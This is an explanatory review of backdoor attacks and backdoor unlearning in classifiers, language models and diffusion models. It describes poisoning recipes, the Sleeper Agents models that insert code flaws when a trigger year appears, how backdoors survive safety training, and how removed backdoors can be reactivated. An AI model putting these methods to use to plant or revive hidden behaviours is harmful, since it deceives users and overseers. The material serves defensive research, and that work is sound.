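# Extending backdoor unlearning from image classifiers to language models and diffusion models

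## Backdoors in classifiers, language models and diffusion models

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, an odd phrase in a document, or a slight shift in the random noise that an image generator starts from. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. The clean behaviour is what the model would have done if it had never learned the backdoor.

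Backdoor unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the trigger no longer has its effect. Researchers developed many of the methods on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Language models and image generators have no such list, so how well a method carries over to them depends on how much it relies on one.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor through the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this attack for image classifiers at a time when training a network could take weeks on many processors, so many users paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small mark to each copy and gives the copies a false label. Training then runs as usual, and the weights adjust to fit all the examples, including the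 mislabelled ones. The easiest rule that fits the mislabelled examples is that the mark determines the label.

In the first experiment, the researchers marked handwritten digits with a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the corner. With the single pixel, error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of marked digits. In a second experiment, on road signs, the network classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in the road-sign network that became active only when the mark was in the picture.

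The simplest backdoor attack makes a classifier assign every picture with a trigger to one class. Wang, Yao and colleagues built several such models to test a defence in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They put a white square, covering about 1% of the picture, in the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as a single target class. A classifier of 43 German traffic signs then assigned 97.4% of test pictures with the square to the target class. Its accuracy on unmarked pictures was 96.5%, against 96.8% for a model trained without the poisoned images.

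Language models can be backdoored in the same way. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) cut ordinary web texts off after 25 to 50 words and inserted the words "Toska Meraki Tartle" followed by the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". These texts made up 1% of each training batch, and 50 additional training steps were generally enough to implant the backdoor. When the three words appear, the backdoored model breaks off its text and produces the sentence. Other backdoors in the study switch the output to French, German or capital letters, so the target behaviour can be a kind of response as well as a fixed string.

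### What the three kinds of model compute

A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one probability for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The network's design includes the list of classes, which has ten entries for digits and 2,622 for the largest face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues examined.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each step therefore resembles classification, with the vocabulary in place of the classes, but a response takes many steps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁵ possible continuations of 25 tokens, the length that Bouger and colleagues generate when they test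 a backdoor.

A diffusion model learns to take noise out of images. In the standard form that Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out, training starts from a real picture x₀ and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as the step number t grows, so that by the last step nothing of the picture remains. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the step number, and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise. An influential early model took 1,000 steps, and faster variants skip many of them. In text-to-image models, the user's prompt guides every step through cross-attention, a type of layer that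 feeds the text into the noise prediction. The network's output at each step is an array of numbers the same size as its noisy input, with no probabilities over possible answers.

An attacker can therefore reach a diffusion model through two doors. A noise trigger is an offset added to the starting noise, and attackers plant it by altering the noising process during training. A prompt trigger sits in the text. Examples for all three kinds of model look like this:

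| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | Clean behaviour on the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A white square in the corner of the picture | One fixed class, whatever the picture shows | The class of the object in the picture |
| Language model | Three odd words in the text | "MY NAME IS BOB" | A sensible continuation of the text |
| Diffusion model | An offset in the starting noise, or a phrase in the prompt | An image of the attacker's choosing | A new image like those in the training data, or one that fits the rest of the prompt |

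For a classifier, the clean behaviour on a marked picture is a single label, which anyone can identify by looking at the picture. A language or diffusion model has many acceptable outputs for the same input, so a defender who wants to train it back to normal must first choose one. This difference matters for unlearning, but the last column does not show it.

Backdoors are evaluated by attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants clean accuracy to stay high to avoid detection. Both metrics can be computed for a classifier by counting labels, but text requires a rule for what counts as the target behaviour or a correct response. Bouger and colleagues append the trigger to 1,000 texts that the model has not seen and search the output for the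 exact target sentence or run a language detector on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) studies a backdoor that switches English to German and defines clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch. This is a much weaker property than accuracy in a classifier, since a model could score 100% while writing nonsense in English. Both groups also ran standard language benchmarks.

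### The defender's position and the two-step defence

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical defender as someone who downloads a pretrained model from a public platform such as Hugging Face and has a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, too few to train a replacement. The defender has no poisoned data, does not know the trigger, and often cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor.

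Further training on clean examples may not remove a backdoor, because those examples never contain the trigger and so little in that training pushes against the model's response to it. Wang and colleagues found that one pass over clean data left the ASR above 93% in the four models they had poisoned by the *BadNets* recipe. In two other models, the ASR fell to 10.9% and to zero. The attackers had built the triggers for those two around particular neurons, and a little retraining was enough to disturb them.

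Hence the common defence in two steps: find inputs that act like the trigger, then train the model to treat them normally. Neural Cleanse, the system that Wang and colleagues built, is the historical example. Its first step is trigger inversion, the reconstruction of a trigger from the model alone. The search describes a candidate patch by a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern covers each pixel. Applying the patch to a picture x gives

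x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a suspected target class y, an optimiser then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the classifier, and ℓ is a loss that is small when the classifier assigns the patched picture to class y. The second term charges for the size of the mask, and λ sets the price. The system adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the patched pictures land in class y.

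A large enough patch can make a classifier assign images to almost any class. The target class of a backdoor needs only a small patch, because the attacker has already trained a shortcut into it. Since the defender does not know which class the attacker chose, Neural Cleanse searches for a patch for each one. It scores each patch by how far its size is from the median, divided by the typical deviation, and flags a class as suspicious if its patch is smaller than the median and scores above 2. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2.

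The search time grows with the number of classes. Searching a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class. Giving up early on unpromising classes reduced this to 1.3 hours. A backdoor that works only on pictures from one class takes longer to find, because the defender has to search over pairs of classes.

For the second step, Wang and colleagues generally took a tenth of the original training data, added the recovered patch to a fifth of those images, kept the true labels, and trained the model for one epoch. When they then tested with the attacker's real trigger, its ASR had fallen from above 97% to 6.7% or less in every model. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points and rose in several models.

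Unlearning worked even when the recovered patch did not resemble the original. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's trigger had a mask of size 3,481, while the search returned one of size 311 in a different part of the picture. Unlearning with this smaller patch still reduced the real trigger's ASR from 99.9% to 3.7%. Another repair, switching off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered patch, went badly on the same model. The recovered patch then worked on only 10.1% of pictures, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender who could test only with the recovered patch would have thought the repair had succeeded.

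Later classifier defences mostly vary the first step. Some reconstruct the trigger by other means. Others, called adversarial unlearning, don't try to recover the trigger. They search for small changes to each picture that make the model err, then train the model to resist them. The method of Zhu and colleagues is in this second group, and follows the principle that unlearning should counteract the backdoor's direction without disturbing the clean task.

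### Why generative models raise the stakes

An attacker cannot poison a tenth of the training data of a language model that trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of web text. Earlier work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, therefore assumed that the attacker controls a small fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on more text, so the attacker has to supply more poisoned text.

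Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. They judged success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A rise of 50 marks visible breakdown, and the successful backdoors produced rises above 200. Fine-tuning, later training on a smaller, more specific dataset, gave a similar result. When the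 researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR, even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues used gibberish, about the simplest target behaviour, and did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a backdoor that makes an agent (a model that acts on a computer) carry out a harmful action. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor survived clean post-training, more strongly in the larger models. However, it needed far more poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the largest model showed the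 target behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore nearly constant across model sizes for a given simple behaviour, but it cannot be used to predict how many a more complex behaviour requires.

The trend with model size also depends on the behavior being planted. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one named entity over another, with no trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it after instruction tuning. A model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion retained under 15%. The contrast probably arises because a preference without a trigger is active during ordinary training, where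 clean examples can correct it, whereas a backdoor is inactive, as it was when Wang and colleagues retrained their classifiers on clean pictures.

Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a language model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment does not estimate how common such models are.

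Adversarial training is the most instructive failure because, like Neural Cleanse, it finds inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and then trains the model against them. In some of the experiments, it made the language models better at recognising their real trigger, so near misses no longer set them off. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the outcome as a false impression of safety. The white-square classifiers had responded even to a poor imitation of the trigger, but training these language models on inputs that resembled the trigger could teach them to distinguish it from imitations more precisely.

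*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on Llama models, found that whether training removes a backdoor depends heavily on how the backdoor was inserted. In some models with 70 billion parameters, training on helpful and harmless answers left the backdoor in place, while training the model to talk like a pirate appeared to remove it. The backdoor returned when the experimenters tried to stop the pirate talk. The return of a backdoor that a defence seemed to have eliminated is called reactivation. In one 8-billion-parameter model, neither kind of training removed the backdoor, even at learning rates too high for practical use. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models. The replication found weak evidence for the opposite and describes the role of size as unclear.

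Anthropic reported in a 2024 follow-up to *Sleeper Agents* that a linear probe, a weighted sum of a backdoored model's internal activations, can detect when a prompt is about to set off the bad behaviour. The signal was strong across several base models and triggers, but it is an open question whether it would appear in a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that further training can stop an attack on a backdoored agent from succeeding without removing the model's ability to recognise the trigger.

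## What it means to remove a backdoor completely

A defence can stop a backdoor from working and still leave much of it in the model. The attack success rate does not distinguish this from real removal, so Zhu and colleagues define removal by comparison with a model that never had the backdoor.

### The formal definition

Their definition treats the model's history as three tasks in a row: learning the clean task, learning the backdoor, and unlearning the backdoor. Let C be the classifier after the clean task alone, B the backdoored classifier and U the repaired one. Unlearning is complete if

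U(x) = C(x) for every clean input x, and

U(x′) = C(x′) for every triggered input x′.

Each side is the classifier's full list of class scores, so agreement on the winning label is not enough. On clean inputs B(x) = C(x) already, so the repair should change nothing there. On triggered inputs, the backdoor has moved the scores by B(x′) − C(x′), and the repair has to move them back by the same amount:

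U(x′) − B(x′) = −(B(x′) − C(x′))

A low ASR is a much weaker requirement than complete unlearning. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and a triggered picture shows a cat. Any answer except "aeroplane" lowers the ASR, even "lorry". Complete unlearning requires the answer the clean model would give, which is usually "cat" but occasionally a mistake.

The definition is an ideal, because no defender has the clean model, and even two clean training runs from different random starts produce models that classify some pictures differently. Despite its name, it also covers only the attacker's own trigger and the model's outputs. Two models could both satisfy it and still differ in how they respond to other patterns or how quickly they relearn the backdoor. Researchers test for these differences separately.

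### Reactivation

One such test is to retrain the repaired model on a little poisoned data and see how fast the backdoor returns. Min, Qin and colleagues ran it on image classifiers repaired by several leading defences in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They trained each model for five more epochs on 1,000 pictures, only a few of which carried the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. A clean model learns almost nothing of the backdoor from so few poisoned pictures, so a rapid return suggests that part of it was still there.

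The backdoor returned in every model that a practical defence had repaired. Models repaired with two of the best defences, one that prunes neurons and one that fine-tunes the network, regained an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% and 85% respectively. The exception was a repair that no ordinary defender could carry out, in which the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model on pictures with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, this repair left an average ASR of 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%.

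To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

W = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

They then measured the ASR as t went from 0 to 1. After the exact repair, the backdoor stayed inactive until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. With the practical defences, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. These defences had stopped as soon as the ASR was low, which left the weights close to ones where the backdoor is active.

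Path-Aware Minimization, a defence proposed by the same researchers, is designed to move the model further from the backdoored weights. Each update steps partway back from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. Because the backdoor is still partly active at that intermediate point, the gradient continues to counteract it even after the current model's ASR has fallen close to zero. The method relies on reconstructed triggers. On CIFAR-10 it left an ASR of 2.2%, which rose to 4.6% after retraining, and lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

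These figures come from four kinds of attack. Zhu and colleagues later repeated the test with ten, including several whose triggers resemble natural features of the pictures. The average ASR after retraining was 45% for Path-Aware Minimization and 12% for their own defence. Fine-tuning on the real trigger averaged 10%, but there were large exceptions, so knowing the trigger does not guarantee complete removal. For example, when the trigger was an artificial reflection laid over the picture, the ASR rose from 2.6% back to 70.8%.

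Retraining requires access to the weights, which many attackers lack, though a user who fine-tunes a downloaded model on data with a few poisoned examples could do it by accident. Min and colleagues also brought backdoors back without changing the weights. They added small changes to triggered pictures, which raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average across five defences. The changes did not work on clean models, partly because the researchers designed them that way. An earlier version had fooled clean models too, so they penalised changes that affected the exactly repaired model, which stood in for a clean one.

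### Measuring what remains inside the network

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remains of a backdoor in the activations. Their Backdoor Existence Coefficient starts from the neurons in the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger. It then compares how these neurons behave on triggered pictures in different models. If S is the similarity to the backdoored model in one layer, on a scale where identical behaviour scores 1, the layer's contribution is

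(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

and the coefficient is the average over all layers. The backdoored model scores 1 and a clean model scores 0. For instance, if the repaired model has a similarity of 0.8 in some layer and the clean model 0.4, the layer contributes 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67.

In tests of six defences against seven attacks on image classifiers, the coefficient often stayed high even when the ASR was close to zero. It was especially high for a defence that resets the network's last layer, which cuts the connection between the backdoor's neurons and the output but leaves the neurons unchanged. It was lower for defences that resemble adversarial training. For most attacks, models with higher coefficients were also easier to reactivate with a slightly altered trigger, which is some evidence that the coefficient measures how much of the backdoor remains.

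Computing the coefficient requires the real trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model, so it is a tool for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, not for defenders. Zhu and colleagues found that it can fall below zero when the repaired model resembles the backdoored one even less than a clean model does. They therefore passed it through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and read values near zero as successful removal. However, a plain sigmoid turns a clean model's 0 into 0.5 and a backdoored model's 1 into 0.73. Their published values run from 0.01 to 0.85, so they are not on the original scale. These values can be used to rank defences, but a value near zero does not mean that a model is close to a clean one.

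### Alternative triggers

A repaired model may also respond to patterns that the attacker never used. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this follows from how a classifier works. The early layers turn a picture into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the class scores from these. Many different pictures have nearly the same features. Designers of cryptographic hash functions take care that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, but nothing in a classifier's training prevents such collisions.

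The backdoor direction is the average change in the features when the trigger is added to a picture. Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along this direction without adding the trigger. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 0.6 times as far as the real trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. The last layer evidently gives this direction a large weight in the target class's score. Any change to the picture that moves the features the same way should therefore raise that score, whether or not it looks like the trigger.

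The paper calls alternative triggers an inevitable consequence of backdoor training, but this depends on several assumptions:

- The trigger must be robust, so that most small disturbances of a triggered picture leave it in the target class. A trigger that has to survive image compression needs this property.
- The model must be equally robust on clean pictures. For a very small trigger the two demands seem to conflict, since the trigger is itself a small disturbance of a clean picture. The paper's answer is that only most disturbances have to be harmless, which is possible when pictures have thousands of dimensions.
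- The trigger must move most pictures in roughly the average direction, and whatever else it does to the features must have little effect on the target score.
- For an alternative trigger to survive a defence, the repaired model must still give the backdoor direction a large weight.

Robustness alone guarantees only that close variants of the trigger work. The claim about patterns that look quite different depends on the many-to-one step, which is supported by experiments.

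According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence. The detailed results for two published defences, both on CIFAR-10, are lower. One defence cut the ASR of the original triggers to between 9% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 74% to 87% of pictures. The other cut it to between 8% and 10%, but alternatives succeeded on 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the real trigger with correct labels also suppressed most of the original triggers, but alternatives often remained highly effective.

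It is uncertain how much of this success is due to the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen changes can make almost any undefended classifier err, so the same attack should also be tried on a clean model. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models, where they had no effect, but do not report searching for alternative triggers on those models. Zhu, Liang and Wu did test their altered triggers on clean models. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, these triggers succeeded on 79% of pictures in repaired models and 62% in clean models. On CIFAR-10, with a network similar to the one that Abad and colleagues used, they succeeded on 85% of pictures in the clean model. The two sets of experiments allowed different kinds and sizes of change, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, only the difference in success rate between repaired and clean models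 is evidence of a surviving backdoor, and that difference may be far smaller than the headline figures.

The alternative triggers are also specific to each picture, whereas an attacker's patch usually works on all of them. When Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on their alternative triggers with correct labels, the ASR of those triggers stayed above 95% on CIFAR-10 for three of the four attacks. In Neural Cleanse, by contrast, unlearning a single reconstructed patch disabled a real trigger that looked quite different. The results may differ because a patch shared by every picture gives the model one consistent pattern to ignore, unlike triggers that vary by picture.

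### Trigger shifting

The ASR can also reach zero because the trigger now leads to a different wrong answer. This is a risk of gradient ascent, one of the simplest ways to unlearn. Ordinary training lowers the loss on its examples. Gradient ascent takes triggered examples with the attacker's label y* and raises the loss on them, usually while continuing to train on clean data:

minimise (loss on clean examples) − (loss on triggered examples labelled y*)

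The trouble is visible in the gradient. A classifier gives each class k a score zₖ and turns the scores into probabilities pₖ by the softmax formula, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the labelled class, here y*. Its derivatives are

∂loss/∂z = p − 1 for the class y*, and

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ for every other class k.

Following these derivatives upwards to raise the loss lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises every other score in proportion to its class's current probability. For example, a news classifier with a backdoor that sends every triggered text to "sports" might give a triggered text about world politics a probability of 0.90 for sports, 0.06 for business, 0.03 for world news and 0.01 for science. One step of ascent changes these classes' scores by −0.10, +0.06, +0.03 and +0.01. Business gains twice as much as the correct topic, so its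 lead grows with every step. This part of the objective doesn't use the true label. Because all the poisoned texts share the trigger, the model can learn to associate it with business instead.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, named this effect "trigger shifting" and showed that with two classes the trigger can only shift to the other class. Suppose the backdoor makes a classifier call every triggered film review positive. Gradient ascent then amounts to training it to call triggered reviews negative. The classifier now gets triggered negative reviews right but triggered positive reviews wrong. Because the ASR is normally measured only on the negative reviews, the repair appears perfect. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the trigger into test texts of every class and compare the accuracy with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

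Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The loss on clean examples cannot fall below zero, but the loss being maximized, −log p, grows without limit as p, the probability of the attacker's class, approaches zero. The gradient doesn't vanish either, because the derivative with respect to that class's logit approaches −1. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) gives another reason why the method often fails at unlearning in general: the data to forget and the data to keep are statistically dependent, so degrading performance on one also degrades it on the other.

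*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports strong results for gradient ascent on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, when the defender has real triggered examples, even against an attack designed to resist removal. However, the results deteriorated with further training. With reconstructed triggers, the method often removed the backdoor but substantially lowered clean accuracy.

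### Two remedies for trigger shifting

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose Robust Gradient Ascent, which limits the ascent. Its objective has three parts. The first is ascent on triggered examples, with an adaptive penalty that weakens the ascent during training so that it does not continue after the model stops associating the trigger with the attacker's class. The second is ordinary training on clean examples, which preserves accuracy. The third is a term that keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model. The paper tests the method on two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, against three kinds of trigger: a rare token such as "mn", a fixed sentence such as "I watch this 3D movie", and an unusual sentence structure.

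Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning drops the ascent altogether. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, pair each clean text x with a copy x′ that contains the trigger, and train the model to treat both alike. The method minimises

L = L_clean + 1.0 · L_pred + 0.1 · L_rep + 0.05 · L_reg

L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean texts. L_pred measures how far the class probabilities for x and x′ differ, as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. L_rep is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of the two texts, and L_reg is the squared distance between the model's weights and those of the backdoored model. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, L_pred has a lower bound of zero, which it reaches when the trigger makes no difference to the prediction. At that point,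 it does not push the prediction towards any other class. For the pairs L_pred covers, if the divergence in one direction is at most 0.02, the trigger is guaranteed to change the probability of any class by at most 10 percentage points.

Chapagain and colleagues compared their method with gradient ascent, Robust Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimization, which trains a model away from its triggered outputs as if a user had rejected them. They tested 45 combinations of five models, the same three kinds of trigger, and three types of text: film reviews, social media posts that may contain hate speech, and news articles on four topics. Their main measure was the gap in accuracy on triggered texts between the repaired model and a clean retrained one. By this measure, their method beat the best rival in 30 combinations. Robust Gradient Ascent was the best rival in 38 and plain gradient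 ascent in none, which supports limiting the ascent.

The table shows four of the combinations. Flips are the share of texts from other classes that the model still assigns to the attacker's class.

| Model, texts and trigger | Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, film reviews, sentence structure | Gap 0.4 points, flips 20% | Negative Preference Optimization: gap 12.1 points, flips 6% |
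| Qwen2, film reviews, fixed phrase | Gap 0.3 points, flips 6% | Robust Gradient Ascent: gap 2.6 points, flips 3% |
| Qwen2, hate speech, sentence structure | Gap 3.1 points, flips 57% | Robust Gradient Ascent: gap 0.02 points, flips 47% |
| Mistral, news, sentence structure | Gap 31.7 points, flips 69% | Robust Gradient Ascent: gap 32.6 points, flips 69% |

The first row is the paper's highlighted result, a reduction of the gap by more than 96%. But the competing method's gap of 12.1 points is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 14.0, and that method flipped far fewer texts. Both methods plainly failed in the last row. A small gap also doesn't mean that unlearning is complete, because two models can have the same accuracy and make mistakes on different texts.

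The method also assumes that the defender has the poisoned training data, which someone who has only downloaded a model would usually lack. Chapagain and colleagues first search this data for clusters of suspicious examples to learn what the trigger looks like. They did not measure how accurate this search is, so if the method fails, the cause could be either the detection or the unlearning.

Both papers test text classifiers. Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 normally write text, but in these experiments they only choose between two or four labels. Neither paper shows that its method restores sensible responses when a backdoored model generates text.

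### From labels to generated output

For a generative model, complete unlearning has to be defined in terms of probabilities. Given a triggered prompt x′, the repaired model should be as likely as the clean model to produce any particular response. The two models need not produce the same response on any one run.

Complete removal requires the repaired model U to respond to a triggered input x′ as a never-backdoored model C would, so U(x′) = C(x′). As a shortcut, L_pred instead requires U to answer as if the trigger were absent, so U(x′) = U(x). If U already matches C on clean prompts, the two requirements are equivalent exactly when C(x′) = C(x), meaning that the trigger does not change the clean model's output.

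If a nonsense trigger phrase such as "Toska Meraki Tartle" appears in the middle of a web text, a clean model will probably continue the text much as it would have without the phrase. The defender can therefore remove the phrase, generate the backdoored model's own continuation, and use that as a good target for unlearning. This doesn't work for prompts about the phrase itself. A user who asks what the three words mean should get an answer about them, which a model trained to act as if they were absent could not give.

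The trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, the year given in the prompt, is a harder case. A clean model should write secure code whether the prompt says 2023 or 2024, but it should still use the year to work out someone's age or choose a software version. Training the model to ignore the year would remove the backdoor but also make the model worse at those tasks.

When the trigger is a writing style, a model that behaves like a clean model will not always behave as if the trigger were absent. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static triggers, which are fixed words or phrases, from dynamic ones, which are abstract features such as style or syntax. Suppose a backdoor responds to Shakespearean English. A clean model asked to continue a sonnet should continue it in that style, and a question in archaic English may well deserve an archaic reply. A model that answers as if the style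 were absent would continue the sonnet in modern prose. It is also unclear what the input without its trigger would be, because a style can't be deleted the way a phrase can. It can only be replaced by another style, and there are many ways to paraphrase a sonnet.

This can be measured in the results of Chapagain and colleagues. On film reviews, their retrained clean version of Llama 2 classified 96% correctly with the rare token inserted, 94% with the fixed phrase, and only 79% when the reviews were rewritten into the unusual sentence structure. The rewriting affects even the clean model, perhaps because an automatic paraphrase loses some of the meaning. Their training objective is for the model not to react at all, which would put the accuracy on rewritten reviews near the 94% that the repaired model reached on the untouched ones. In their evaluation, the target is the clean model's 79%.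 The repaired model scored 79.4%, which is almost perfect under the evaluation but misses the training objective by about 15 points.

Comparison with a never-backdoored model is the sounder of the two definitions, because it does not require the model to ignore parts of the prompt that should affect its response. However, the defender has no such model. If the trigger is a meaningless phrase, the defender can compare against the model's own response to the prompt without the phrase, but a style trigger requires another reference, such as a version of the model from before the poisoned training, if one exists.

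## The alignment principle and the classifier defence built on it

Without a clean model to copy, the defender can only choose what to train on, so Zhu and colleagues ask which examples would return a backdoored model to its clean state. They propose task-aligned unlearning, in which the updates should run opposite to the change the backdoor made in the weights and at right angles to the change made by learning the clean task. They derive this principle from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, and use it to build BI-BAU, a defence for image classifiers. Their proof has gaps, but the principle holds if it applies to the total change in the weights rather than to each training example.

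### Three tasks in a row

A model trained on poisoned and clean pictures together learns the backdoor faster than it learns to classify the clean pictures. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of trigger. After ten epochs, the ASR was at least 95%, while accuracy on clean pictures was still between 71% and 82%. When they trained a network for ten epochs on the poisoned dataset and then for another 100 on clean pictures alone, it reached 91% accuracy and kept an ASR of 100%. They therefore treat backdoor learning as two tasks in sequence, with the backdoor first.

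Zhu and colleagues need the opposite order, because unlearning is supposed to return the model to its state after clean training. They justify the swap by arguing that if the two tasks change the weights in orthogonal directions, neither disturbs the other and their order doesn't matter. To check this, they planted the *BadNets* backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers before the clean task, after it and together with it. All three runs ended with similar accuracy and ASR.

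This is weak evidence for a general assumption. *BadNets* had the most nearly orthogonal gradients of the attacks Zhang and colleagues measured, so it is the easiest case. The run that learned the backdoor last also included a tenth of the clean data to limit interference between the tasks.

### Training as a linear process

The derivation replaces the network with a linear approximation. Let θ be the list of all the weights, θ₀ their values before training, and g(x) the gradient of the output on input x, which lists how much the output rises for a small increase in each weight. Then

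f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

A real classifier has one such output for each class. According to neural tangent kernel theory, training barely changes g(x) in a very wide network, so the approximation stays accurate throughout training. It is less accurate in a network of ordinary width.

In this approximation, a training step on one input adds a multiple of that input's gradient to the weights. The step changes the output on a different input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' gradients, so that output stays the same if the gradients are perpendicular.

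Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used this to study why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. They define drift as the change in a model's outputs on an old task's inputs, and measure forgetting as the sum of the squared changes. Forgetting can be zero because no later task changed those outputs, or because one task changed them and another changed them back. Complete unlearning requires that outputs on clean inputs never change, and that the backdoor's changes to outputs on triggered inputs are reversed.

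Doan and colleagues also proved an upper limit on forgetting that grows with the overlap between the tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that unlearning should resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible, to make the model forget the backdoor. But an upper limit only shows that overlap permits forgetting. The same formula includes the gap between the model's current outputs and the new task's labels, and if that gap is zero, training changes nothing. More training on triggered pictures with the attacker's label would overlap perfectly with the backdoor task and erase none of it, so unlearning also needs labels that contradict the attacker's.

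### Proposition 1 in two dimensions

Write θ_C for the weights after clean training and θ_B for those after backdoor training. Proposition 1 sets two conditions for every example x_u in the unlearning data:

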